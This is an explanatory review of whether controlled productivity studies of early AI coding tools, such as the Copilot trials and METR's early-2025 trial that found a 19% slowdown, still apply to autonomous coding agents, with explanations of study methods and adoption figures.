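# Whether early studies of AI coding tools still apply to autonomous coding agents

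## What is in dispute, and how do autonomous agents differ from earlier coding tools?

AI coding tools use a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text and code, to write or change software. The first to spread widely, from 2022, suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. By 2026, a programmer could give an agent a written description of a task, do something else, and come back to a finished change. Throughout this period, economists and software researchers have tried to measure how much these tools speed up programming, but most of their controlled measurements come from the earlier part.

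People disagree about whether those measurements still apply. Some argue that they are out of date because the early tools were weaker, did a smaller part of the job and needed a person at the keyboard. On this view, a result such as the 19% slowdown in a trial of early 2025 describes products that have since changed greatly. Others reply that writing code is only part of the job. Someone still has to check a change, fit it into the rest of the program and decide to ship it, and writing code faster does little for those steps. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) offers evidence for both sides. With all the tools up to and including autonomous agents, developers recorded 180% more commits (bundles of code changes) but only 30% more releases (numbered versions that users can install). Both arguments could be partly right. Much depends on how much of the work people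 still have to do, and on whether better tools reduce it.

### From issue to release

Suppose a user of a bookkeeping program finds that exported spreadsheets lose their last row. Someone describes the problem in an issue, an entry in the project's task list on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. To fix it, a developer creates a branch, a separate line of the code that she can change without affecting anyone else's work. She finds the loop that stops one row too early, corrects it, runs the tests and records the change as a commit. She then opens a pull request, which proposes the change to the rest of the team. A colleague reads it and asks for a test with an empty table. She adds one in a second commit, the colleague approves, and one of them merges the branch into the main code. Users get the fix only when the maintainers package the main code as a release, perhaps along with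 forty other changes.

For a one-line bug fix, nearly all the time goes into finding the fault and then testing, reviewing and releasing the change. AI tools differ considerably in how many of these steps they cover.

### Four ways of using AI on the same change

GitHub launched Copilot, a code completion tool, in June 2022. Demirer and colleagues call it the first widely adopted coding assistant based on a language model. Chat followed in November 2022 with ChatGPT. Programmers described a problem and pasted the answer into their own files, until Copilot and the code editor Cursor built chat into the editor in September 2023. A study is pre-agentic if its participants had only code completion or chat.

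Unlike earlier coding tools, an agent runs in a loop. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, until it completes a goal. A surrounding program, called the harness, sends the task to the model. If the model's reply requests a tool, such as opening a file or running the tests, the harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is done. To fix an export with a missing row, for example, an agent might search the code for the export function, edit that function's loop, run the tests, read an error message and try again.

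Interactive agents, which work in this way while the programmer watches, arrived in early 2025. Copilot's agent mode and Anthropic's Claude Code both date from that February. Autonomous agents followed within months. OpenAI announced its cloud-based agent Codex in May 2025, shortly before GitHub announced its own, according to Neowin's *Microsoft takes on OpenAI Codex with the new GitHub Copilot coding agent* (2025). GitHub (2025) put its agent into public preview on 19 May. A developer assigns it an issue as she would to a colleague. The agent works in the background on a cloud machine, runs the project's tests, pushes its commits to a draft pull request and tags her for review when it finishes. The project's existing rules on who may merge what still apply.

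The table shows what people do at each step. It follows the workflow that Demirer and colleagues describe, with chat added.

| Step | Code completion | Chat | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Programmer reads it and plans the fix | Programmer reads it and may ask for an explanation | Programmer turns it into a prompt | Programmer assigns it to the agent |
| Code | Programmer types, and accepts or rejects suggestions | Programmer asks, pastes the answer and adapts it | Programmer watches the edits and test runs, and approves or redirects them | Nobody needs to be present |
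| Commit | Programmer makes it | Programmer makes it | Programmer makes it, or lets the agent do so | Agent makes it |
| Pull request | Programmer opens it | Programmer opens it | Programmer opens it, often with the agent's summary | Agent opens it |
| Review | Colleague reads code that the programmer wrote | Colleague reads code that the programmer adapted | Colleague reads code that the programmer watched | Programmer or colleague sees the code for the first time |
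| Merge | Team decides | Team decides | Team decides | Team decides |
| Release | Maintainers package and publish | Maintainers package and publish | Maintainers package and publish | Maintainers package and publish |

The largest change is in the review row. With code completion, the programmer checks each suggestion as she types, so much of the human time spent checking, correcting and approving the AI's work is part of writing the code. With an autonomous agent, that work comes at the end, when a person reviews a whole change they haven't seen before. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), following Li and colleagues, describes this as a shift from code that humans write with an agent's help to code that agents write and humans review. The bottom two rows are slightly simplified. Demirer and colleagues assign AI no role in releases, and some teams already use AI to help with review.

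*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) lists four ways agents differ from the older assistants: they need less continuous guidance, work across many files, break tasks into steps themselves, and contribute mainly through pull requests. The line between interactive and autonomous use is much less clear. Codex and Claude Code can work either way, as Demirer and colleagues point out, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises. Often the difference is just a setting, since a user who approves every command has an interactive agent but can also set the harness to accept everything and let it run unattended.

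A pull request that carries Claude Code's signature may come from an agent that worked alone for an hour or from a programmer who approved every edit. Studies that sort agents by product or by such signatures therefore mix autonomous and supervised use to some degree.

### How far agents have spread

Adoption figures vary widely because studies count different things. The broadest measure is the share of projects with any trace of an agent, such as a configuration file or a commit that names the agent as co-author. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports traces in 15–19% of GitHub projects in mid-October 2025. Robbes and colleagues found them in 22–29% of 128,018 projects by 21 February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the count in early April and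 found traces in 26–33% of the older projects and 72–76% of projects that began after August 2025.

The figure for new projects is probably higher than the norm. A project needed 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code to enter the sample, and an agent helps a young project reach those thresholds. Many of the new projects were also tools for AI agents themselves. However, all these counts omit some agent use, because users can switch the traces off.

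Agents' share of the work is smaller than the share of projects that have adopted them, because a single trace of an agent is enough to count a project as an adopter. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers, commits with an AI signature rose from 1.6% of non-bot commits in December 2025 to 6.7% by March 2026. GitHub's annual report, Octoverse, gives higher figures for pull requests, with agents starting 17% in March 2026 and over 40% in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026). Octoverse's totals generally include private as well as public code, and EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that they measure activity, not software quality.

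Few of these figures separate autonomous from interactive use. GitHub's data on Copilot comes closest. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), the share of Copilot's monthly users who used agent features rose from 35% to 55% in a year. Use of the cloud agent, which works unattended, grew by 230%, while use of the chat-style agent grew by 85%.

### How researchers measure the effect

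Programmers who choose a new tool differ from those who do not. They may be more enthusiastic, busier, or about to start a large project. Simply comparing users with non-users would attribute the effects of these differences to the tool, an error researchers call a selection effect.

Randomised trials avoid self-selection by assigning access to a tool at random. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, in which a random subset of developers received code completion. Across 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by an estimated 26%. Even with that many developers, the estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Trials are also slow enough that a tool may have changed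 considerably by the time the results appear.

Difference-in-differences can estimate an agent's effect without random assignment. For example, if projects that adopted an agent in June went from 100 to 150 commits a month, while similar projects without one went from 100 to 120, the estimated effect is the adopters' gain of 50 minus the others' gain of 20, or 30 commits a month. This assumes that the adopters would also have gained 20 without the agent, which nobody can observe directly.

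An event study offers a partial check by making the same comparison separately for each week or month before and after adoption. If the adopters were already pulling ahead before adoption, something other than the agent was causing it. The later months show whether the effect lasts. Agarwal and colleagues compared 401 code repositories that adopted an agent as their first visible AI tool with 606 similar repositories, and found 36% more commits on average after adoption but about 111% more in the month of adoption. Some of that spike may arise because they date adoption by the first pull request from an agent, and a month with such a pull request is likely to be busy anyway. They also kept only repositories with at least ten such pull requests, which leaves out teams that tried an agent and dropped it.

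By 2025 it had also become hard to find programmers who used no AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. The two had to match in activity over the previous 12 weeks and be similarly active on the adoption date, so that a burst of work at that moment would not be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Anything else that changed on GitHub during that year could also affect the estimate, so they tested for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

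### Converting time into speed

Some studies report the time a task takes, others the speed of work or throughput, the number of units of work completed in a given period. To compare them, divide 1 by the ratio of the new time to the old:

speed with the tool ÷ speed without it = 1 ÷ (time with the tool ÷ time without it)

Speed uplift is the time a task used to take divided by the time it takes now. If a task takes 19% more time, the uplift is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84, so the programmer works at 0.84 times the former speed. If it takes 18% less time, the uplift is 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22. The phrase "50% faster" is best avoided because some writers use it to mean half the time (twice the speed) and others to mean one and a half times the speed (a third less time).

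A rise in throughput can be converted to time saved per task only if developers worked the same hours on tasks of the same size. Under that condition, the 26% rise in completed tasks that Cui and colleagues found equals an uplift of 1.26, or 21% less time per task. Percentage increases are added to the original amount, so 180% more commits means 2.8 times as many. Statistical papers often give effects on a logarithmic scale, where an estimate of *b* corresponds to a factor of *e* to the power *b*. Agarwal and colleagues' estimate for commits is 0.309, which gives a factor of 1.36, the 36% increase above.

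### Size, sign and mechanism

An old study's result has a size (how large the effect was), a sign (whether the tool helped or hurt) and a mechanism (what produced the effect). One of these can be out of date while another is still sound.

The size and direction of a tool's effect can change while the mechanism stays the same. In an invented example, a fix takes 100 minutes without AI: 60 to write the code and 40 to understand the issue, test the fix and submit it. An early tool cuts the writing to 30 minutes but adds 49 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, so the fix takes 119 minutes. A later tool cuts the writing to 5 minutes and the added work to 37, so the fix takes 82 minutes. The later tool saves time overall, but prompting, waiting and checking take up a larger share of the job, 45% against 41%. Someone relying on the first result would wrongly predict a slowdown with the later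 tool but correctly predict where the time would go.

The size and sign of an effect can also carry over when the explanation does not. Code completion might give an uplift of 1.22 because people type less, while an autonomous agent might give the same uplift because the programmer runs two tasks at once, each more slowly than before. Advice based on the old explanation, such as which tasks to give the tool, could then fail.

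Demirer and colleagues express the review mechanism as a formula. When a person has to check an agent's work, the useful output is the smaller of *a*, the amount the agent produces, and *φh*, where *h* is the hours of human review and *φ* is the amount a reviewer can check in an hour. Suppose an agent produces 30 changes a day and a reviewer has two hours to check them, at five changes an hour. The team gets 10 usable changes, and would still get 10 if the agent produced 300. If the agent's code were clean enough for the reviewer to check ten changes an hour, the team would get 20, but review would still be the limit. The limit disappears only when *φ* becomes so large that the agent's output needs practically no human checking. Testing whether the mechanism still applies therefore requires evidence on how much human time each change needs, which benchmark scores and commit counts don't provide.

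## What did studies of code completion and chat tools find?

Researchers tested the early tools by timing programmers on a fixed exercise or by counting what they produced in their ordinary jobs. Most of the controlled evidence is about code completion, and chat was tested mainly as one feature among several.

### Timed exercises

The best-known result is from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, in which Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) reported that Copilot cut the time for a programming task by 55.8%. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers through Upwork and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript that would read a web request and return the right file or error code. Participants started with a skeleton program, a written specification and 12 automatic tests, and timing stopped at the first commit that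 passed all 12. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, an uplift of 2.26. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the time saved of 21% to 89%, or an uplift of 1.3 to 9. The averages also cover only the 35 people in each group who finished, leaving out 10 with Copilot and 15 without.

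In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) describe a trial from the summer of 2024 in which 96 Google engineers did a task closer to everyday work at a large company. Each engineer received an existing change of ten files and 474 lines, and had to turn it into a service that logs messages to Google's internal storage, update the build and test files, and get the tests to pass. Half of them used three AI features: code completion, a paste function that adapts code to its new surroundings, and a box for describing an edit in words. The other half switched these features off.

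The engineers with AI took an average of 96 minutes, about 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038). The better-known figure of 21% comes from a model that adjusts for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI. That estimate is not statistically significant, since its confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more.

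Most of the researchers in both trials worked for the companies that made the tools. Some laboratory experiments found a gain, but Cui and colleagues point to one from 2022, by Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, that found no significant difference in completion time.

### Output at work

The three company trials that Cui and colleagues pooled ran in 2022 and 2023 and counted weekly pull requests. The combined gain of 26% comes from three noisy estimates: 27% at Microsoft (standard error 13), 18% at Accenture (19) and 54% at the unnamed company (43). Only Microsoft's is statistically significant on its own. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs removed 42% of its participants. The remaining data lacked some usage records and showed a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

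The 26% estimate applies to developers who took up Copilot because the trial offered it to them, a smaller group than everyone with access. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who received the offer signed up in the first two weeks. Over the first 29 weeks, the offer raised pull requests by an estimated 3.9%, compared with 22% for actual users. The second estimate is the first divided by the difference in Copilot use between developers who received the offer and those who didn't, which works out at about 18 percentage points. Dividing also magnifies the uncertainty, and neither estimate is statistically significant. The 26% estimate covers a longer period and gives more weight to the weeks when use differed most.

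Some workplace studies found no measurable change. In *Dear Diary* (2024), Butler, Suh and colleagues studied engineers at a large multinational software company, randomly assigning those new to Copilot to work with or without it for three weeks. Activity logs showed no significant effect on pull requests, the amount of code changed or time spent in development tools. However, a quarter of each group did not follow its instructions, and the final sample had only 35 people with Copilot and 29 without it. Cui and colleagues could not measure the effect precisely even with about 1,500 developers at Microsoft, so a trial this small could easily miss a 26% gain. The engineers came to like the tools more and find them more useful, but did not trust them more.

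*Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) is a longer study, covering two years of commits from 25 Copilot users and 14 non-users at NAV IT, the technology department of Norway's welfare agency. The users felt more productive, but there was no statistically significant change in how much they committed after adopting Copilot. They had already been more active than the non-users before they adopted it, which is a selection effect. Uplevel, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, likewise concluded in *Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?* that Copilot "neither helped nor hurt".

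The table converts the results to speed uplift where possible. The conversion for Cui and colleagues assumes that working hours and pull request size stayed the same.

| Study | Tool | People and work | Result | Uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | 95 freelancers, toy web server | 55.8% less time | 2.26 (1.3 to 9) |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | 4,867 developers, ordinary work | 26% more pull requests | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.46) |
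| Paradis and colleagues | Three Google features, 2024 | 96 engineers, logging service | 21% less time (adjusted) | 1.27 (0.97 to 1.67) |
| Butler and colleagues | Copilot, three weeks | 64 engineers, ordinary work | No significant change in activity | Not available |
| Stray and colleagues | Copilot, two years of data | 39 staff, ordinary work, not randomised | No significant change in commits | Not available |

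### Why the results differ

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this literature, notes that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect than the original 55%, and that Cui and colleagues found one about half as large. The gap is wider than that, because the original figure measures time saved and the later one measures added output. Developers who take 55.8% less time do 126% more work per hour, compared with the 26% increase in pull requests in the company trials.

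Part of the explanation is that the exercise consisted almost entirely of coding, which is only part of a programmer's job. Butler and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers spent 21% of their time coding. If a project takes 100 hours, 21 of them coding, and Copilot cuts the coding time by 55.8%, the project would take about 88 hours, and output per hour would rise by only 13%. Even if the coding took no time, output per hour would rise by only 27%.

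Cui and colleagues' estimate of 26% is close to that ceiling, which is surprising for a tool that suggests a few lines at a time. Copilot may also have saved time outside coding, since the engineers in *Dear Diary* often used AI instead of a web search. Developers may also have spent more of their day coding or split their work into smaller pull requests. Or the true effect may be near the lower end of the interval. The trials cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

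The toy server was also an unusually good fit for code completion because it was a standard program with a full specification and existing tests. Google's engineers first had to find their way through unfamiliar code and internal systems. Paradis and colleagues put more weight on the difference in participants, since Peng and colleagues recruited freelancers of widely varying experience and Google's trial had only its own full-time engineers.

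The measured effect depends on the outcome chosen, even within one trial. Cui and colleagues found 38% more builds (attempts to compile the program), 26% more pull requests and 14% more commits, though the increase in commits was not statistically significant. More builds could mean more finished work or more trial and error. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, which is consistent with more trial and error. A later non-experimental study by Demirer and colleagues estimated that code completion increased commits by 40%.

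These studies do not clearly show that newcomers gain more than experienced staff. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 39% among developers with shorter tenure and 13% among those with longer tenure, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Peng and colleagues also found larger gains among less experienced programmers, but the difference fell just short of significance. At Google, senior engineers gained slightly more, though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71).

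These comparisons don't separate skill from knowledge of the code. A long-serving Microsoft developer usually works on code she knows and may need few suggestions, while a senior engineer in Google's exercise was as new to the files as anyone else. Familiarity with the code may therefore matter more than years of experience, and the early-2025 trial that found a slowdown tested developers on projects they knew well.

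### What the trials left unmeasured

In both exercises, the work ended once the tests passed. Nobody had to review, merge or maintain the code, and Peng and colleagues did not examine its quality. Cui and colleagues tracked pull requests through review at Microsoft. The approval rate rose by about 10%, a good sign for quality. The time from opening a pull request to merging it fell by 7%, but the standard error was 25 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop of more than half to an increase of more than 40%.

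Even a precise estimate of that delay would not show how long people spent reviewing, because a pull request can wait two days for a ten-minute review. None of these trials measured reviewers' hours, so they cannot show how many changes a person could check in an hour or whether Copilot changed that number.

A trial that counts each developer's own output can also miss work that the tool shifts to colleagues. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), an observational study of Copilot's 2021 preview, found that core contributors to open-source projects reviewed more code and committed less of their own.

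None of the tools worked unattended, so the time a task took was also the time the programmer spent on it. An autonomous agent might work for an hour while the programmer does something else, then need 20 minutes of her time to check the result. Timing the task from start to finish would give 80 minutes, four times as long as she spent on it.

Trials that give everyone the same exercise, such as writing a JavaScript server, also cannot show whether a tool changes what people attempt. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub and found that the number of programming languages they used in a month rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9, when they adopted Claude Code. The agent may not have caused the whole increase, since some developers probably adopted it because they were about to start a project in an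 unfamiliar language.

### What the results can say about an agent

The effect sizes do not carry over to agents. The 71 minutes that Peng and colleagues measured were mostly spent writing code with suggestions, whereas an agent can write the whole server itself. At best, their study shows the direction of the effect, which is that AI help saves time on a small, fully specified task with ready-made tests. The savings probably came from less typing and searching, which matters little once the programmer no longer writes the code.

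Google's trial is weaker evidence of a speedup, because its adjusted interval includes a small slowdown. Engineers who coded for at least five hours a day appeared to benefit more, and Paradis and colleagues suggest that this is because the tools required so much checking and editing. Skill at reading code could matter more with agents, which deliver much more code at once. But the difference between heavy and light coders was not statistically significant, so this remains a hypothesis.

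Cui and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI coding tools have a positive effect in real jobs, but only on the number of pull requests. That count is harder to interpret when an agent can open pull requests itself. Their explanation for the gap between laboratory and workplace results is more useful: coding is only part of the job, so not all the time saved on it turns into extra output. This still applies to agents if people do the rest of the work, but less so if the agent also does the testing and debugging.

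We can infer little about the size or sign of an agent's effect from the null results, because the studies were too small to rule out a moderate gain even for Copilot. The diaries that Butler and colleagues collected suggest a possible mechanism, since one of the most common complaints was that checking the generated code cancelled out the time it saved. These complaints were impressions rather than measurements, and the engineers were mostly checking short suggestions in code they were already writing.

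## How did the early-2025 trial find a 19 percent slowdown?

To find out whether checking AI code cancels out the time it saves, researchers need to time programmers at their ordinary work and watch what they do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did both in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had saved them time.

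### How the trial worked

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs and missing features, preferably small enough to finish in two hours. They then forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. For each issue, METR simulated a coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI.

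On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI, including AI code completion. METR paid them $150 an hour, provided Cursor and trained them to use its agent. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers finalized their lists of issues before random assignment, so splitting the same work into more pull requests could not inflate the result the way it might have in the company trials. The recorded time covered all of a developer's work on an issue, from understanding it to making the changes a reviewer asked for. It therefore included the time the developer spent checking the AI's output, but not the days spent waiting for a review or the time colleagues spent reviewing.

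Developers finished 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. On average, the AI-allowed issues took 34% longer, but they also happened to be slightly harder. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for them without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* × log *F* + *ε*

*T* is the time an issue took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The constants *α* and *δ* relate forecasts to actual times, and *ε* is whatever the forecast misses. The estimate of *β* means that, for issues with the same forecast, work took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the speed uplift of 0.84 has an interval of 0.72 to 0.98. The slowdown is barely statistically significant,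 and its size is very uncertain.

### What the developers believed

Before the random assignment, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. In the exit survey, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. For an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI, their estimate implies 80 minutes with AI, while the measured slowdown implies 119. Outside experts' forecasts were further off. METR described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

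The developers were reasonably good at judging how long issues would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, where 1 is a perfect match. They could also tell which issues suited AI. There was no slowdown on issues where they forecast that AI would save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. But they greatly overestimated how much AI would help overall.

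Developers gave the 20% estimate as a single figure for the whole study, not issue by issue, in exit interviews that took place between a day and about six weeks after their last issue. Some may have reported their general opinion of AI more than their memory of these tasks.

AI may also have made the work feel easier without making it faster. Some developers told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. One participant, who maintains a JavaScript program that imitates a web browser, later said that getting the agent to write repetitive tests was like a game, more engaging than typing them out but probably no quicker. Two of this participant's AI-allowed tasks took more than four hours each, against estimates of 30 minutes and one hour. But single tasks are weak evidence about the average, because developers misjudged tasks in both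 directions, with and without AI. One bug fix without AI, for example, took 6 minutes instead of the estimated 20.

The false belief helps explain the slowdown, because developers were free to ignore the AI and could have stopped using it if they had noticed it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism as a likely cause. It explains why developers kept using the AI, but not why the AI made them slower.

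### Where the time went

To see how developers spent their time, the researchers watched 143 hours of screen recordings and labelled each activity to within about ten seconds. After they removed faulty recordings and those in which a developer had broken the rules, 84 hours remained, covering 74 issues. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen.

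Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI-allowed issues, and waiting took about 4%. If an issue takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 without, these two activities account for roughly 16 minutes, which is less than the 19 extra minutes even if AI saved no coding time. Developers spent a smaller share of their time coding when AI was allowed, so prompting, idle time or other work probably added a good deal too.

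The 9% probably understates the time spent checking the AI's code, though. It includes reading and tidying that code, but the labellers counted running tests on it as testing. They also started with the shorter recordings, and those may not be typical.

One participant recalled that, before the trial, they spent much of the time AI saved on social media, because a quick look while a prompt was running lasted far longer than the prompt. This participant was more disciplined during the trial, but the higher share of idle time is consistent with the account. Time lost this way depends more on habits and waiting times than on the quality of the code.

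### The proposed causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. The trial was too small to test each one separately, and they describe the analysis as speculative. The table lists the five, along with waiting, which they class as unclear. The last column separates causes that a better tool could remove from those that come from the people and projects.

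| Proposed cause | Main evidence | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the code | Larger slowdown on the kinds of task developers knew best | Setting |
| Large, old projects | Developers' comments, and larger gains in earlier trials on small exercises | Setting and tool |
| Unstated knowledge and standards | Interviews and notes | Setting and tool |
| Unreliable output | Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated | Tool |
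| Over-optimism about AI | Forecasts and exit survey | Developers' beliefs |
| Waiting for the AI (unclear) | 4% of time, and mixed comments | Tool |

Familiarity is the best-supported explanation, because the researchers could compare issues within the trial. For the second half of the issues, developers rated their experience with that type of task and how much documentation they would need. The slowdown was larger on issues where they had more experience or needed less documentation. One developer said of a specialised area that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as a commit) for the first time, estimated that AI had saved three hours. This supports the suggestion from the company trials that knowing the code matters more than years in the job.

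The evidence on project size is weaker because Becker and colleagues report no similar comparison between larger and smaller projects. They rely on developers' comments, for example that the AI edited unrelated parts of a long file, and on the contrast with exercises such as the toy web server, but those exercises differed from this trial in many other ways.

Old projects also have rules that nobody has written down. One developer said a particular line had to stay because of an odd backward-compatibility case, which the AI had no way of knowing. The maintainer of the browser program found that the agent ignored even conventions visible in every neighbouring test file, such as including a link to the relevant bug. With a carefully refined prompt, it could write three or four good tests in a row, but sooner or later it went wrong and needed a restart. How well an AI picks up the standards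 of its setting depends on the tool.

Unreliable output is the cause that depends most clearly on the tool. Developers rejected more than half of what the AI generated, not counting three who used their own Cursor subscriptions. All developers said they had to modify the code they kept, and 56% said they often made major changes. Three quarters read every line. One spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve an issue, then undid everything and wrote the fix by hand.

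Better models could make the output more reliable and the waits shorter, but the tool would still have to save time for experienced maintainers who already work fast without AI. A good enough tool could do that, so even the causes in the setting don't guarantee a slowdown. Becker and colleagues likewise write that more reliable or faster AI could speed up these same developers, and that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

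The work itself may also have differed when developers could use AI. They spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not. They also wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work with AI allowed. Neither difference is statistically significant. The extra code could mean that developers did more than the issues required, which would explain part of the slowdown. If so, developers who said AI had made them expand their tasks should have slowed down more than the rest, but they slowed down less.

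### Inexperience, sample size and choice of tasks

Inexperience with the tools, a common objection to the result, was probably not the main cause of the slowdown. Almost all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others. Practice during the trial doesn't seem to have helped much either, since leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed issues each developer did made little difference.

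The paper originally showed one apparent exception to the slowdown, a speedup of about 25% on issues done by developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but that group had only one developer. After publication, a second participant reported having had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. Including this developer, who had slowed down, moves the group's estimate to roughly zero. Two people are too few to establish or rule out a benefit from long practice.

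The maintainer of the browser program had little previous experience with agents but doubted that this mattered much, because agent mode was easy to learn. The maintainer also thought, however, that spending more time on custom rules and tools could help someone who used agents every day. The trial's participants were beginners and moderately experienced users of Cursor, so it provides little evidence about people who have organised their whole way of working around agents.

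The trial had only 16 developers, but it randomly assigned 246 issues to be done with or without AI, and each developer worked under both conditions. Differences in skill between developers therefore matter less than they would if half had used AI and half had not. Three quarters of the developers had an estimated slowdown, though the individual estimates are very imprecise. The interval for one participant ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup.

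Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways, and every version showed a slowdown.

| Version of the analysis | Extra time with AI |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Simple averages, with no correction for difficulty | 34% |
| Without 25 early issues that used a different random assignment | 20% |
| Time taken from screen recordings | 25% |
| Self-reported time for the same recorded issues | 24% |
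| Only developers with similar editors in both conditions | 24% |
| Only developers who accidentally left no issue unfinished | 21% |
| Extreme assumptions about missing review times | 14% and 23% |

These checks make a simple measurement error unlikely, but they reuse the same 16 people. The interval became somewhat wider when the researchers resampled first developers and then issues, to account for chance in which developers were selected. Since the main interval begins at 2%, a wider one could include zero. METR found the developers through its own contacts and by writing to active contributors, so they were not a random sample. Developers who relied heavily on AI may have declined because they would have had to give it up for half their tasks.

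The choice of tasks is harder to rule out as an influence on the result. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the issues on the list, but developers chose those issues. They told the researchers that these were normal issues from the smaller end of their work. Becker and colleagues could not tell which way this would bias the result, since small, clear tasks may be easier for both an AI and an expert.

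One participant later said they had withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and had left out large, open-ended new work because it was hard to define in advance. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. The researchers checked the 24 issues that developers deliberately dropped after the coin flip and found no sign that the ban on AI was the reason, but this check could not cover tasks that developers never submitted.

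Critics have also objected to the hourly pay because it rewards slow work. But developers were paid hourly both with and without AI, so the pay would produce a slowdown only if it affected them more when they used AI. METR decided against a bonus for each finished issue because developers might then have split up their issues or lowered their standards. The experiment more plausibly encouraged people to use AI too much, as several developers said it sometimes did. Those who reported experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible had a larger estimated slowdown than those who used it as normal, but Becker and colleagues saw no clear difference between the groups.

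### Was it a trial of agents?

Researchers disagree about whether to group the trial with early studies of AI coding tools or with studies of agents. Demirer and colleagues cite it as evidence on agentic coding tools and classify Cursor as an interactive agent. Robbes and colleagues also list it under studies of coding agents, and say it attributes the slowdown to inefficient delegation of tasks. None of the 21 causes in the trial's paper has that name, and the closest is over-optimism, which may have led developers to use AI where it did not help. Agarwal and colleagues are less consistent, describing early versions of Copilot and Cursor as pre-agentic but later including the trial among the first studies of agentic tools.

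The argument for calling the trial agentic is that developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the issues where AI was allowed. METR also considered them trained only once they could prompt the agent, accept its changes and reverse them.

The argument against applying the trial to autonomous coding agents is that its developers used an early agent under close supervision. They completed most issues in February and March 2025, before OpenAI and GitHub announced their cloud agents. One participant could not remember whether they had used agents at the start. In a separate preliminary test, METR found that agents running unattended on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix for some of the same projects. But they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so their work was not ready to merge.

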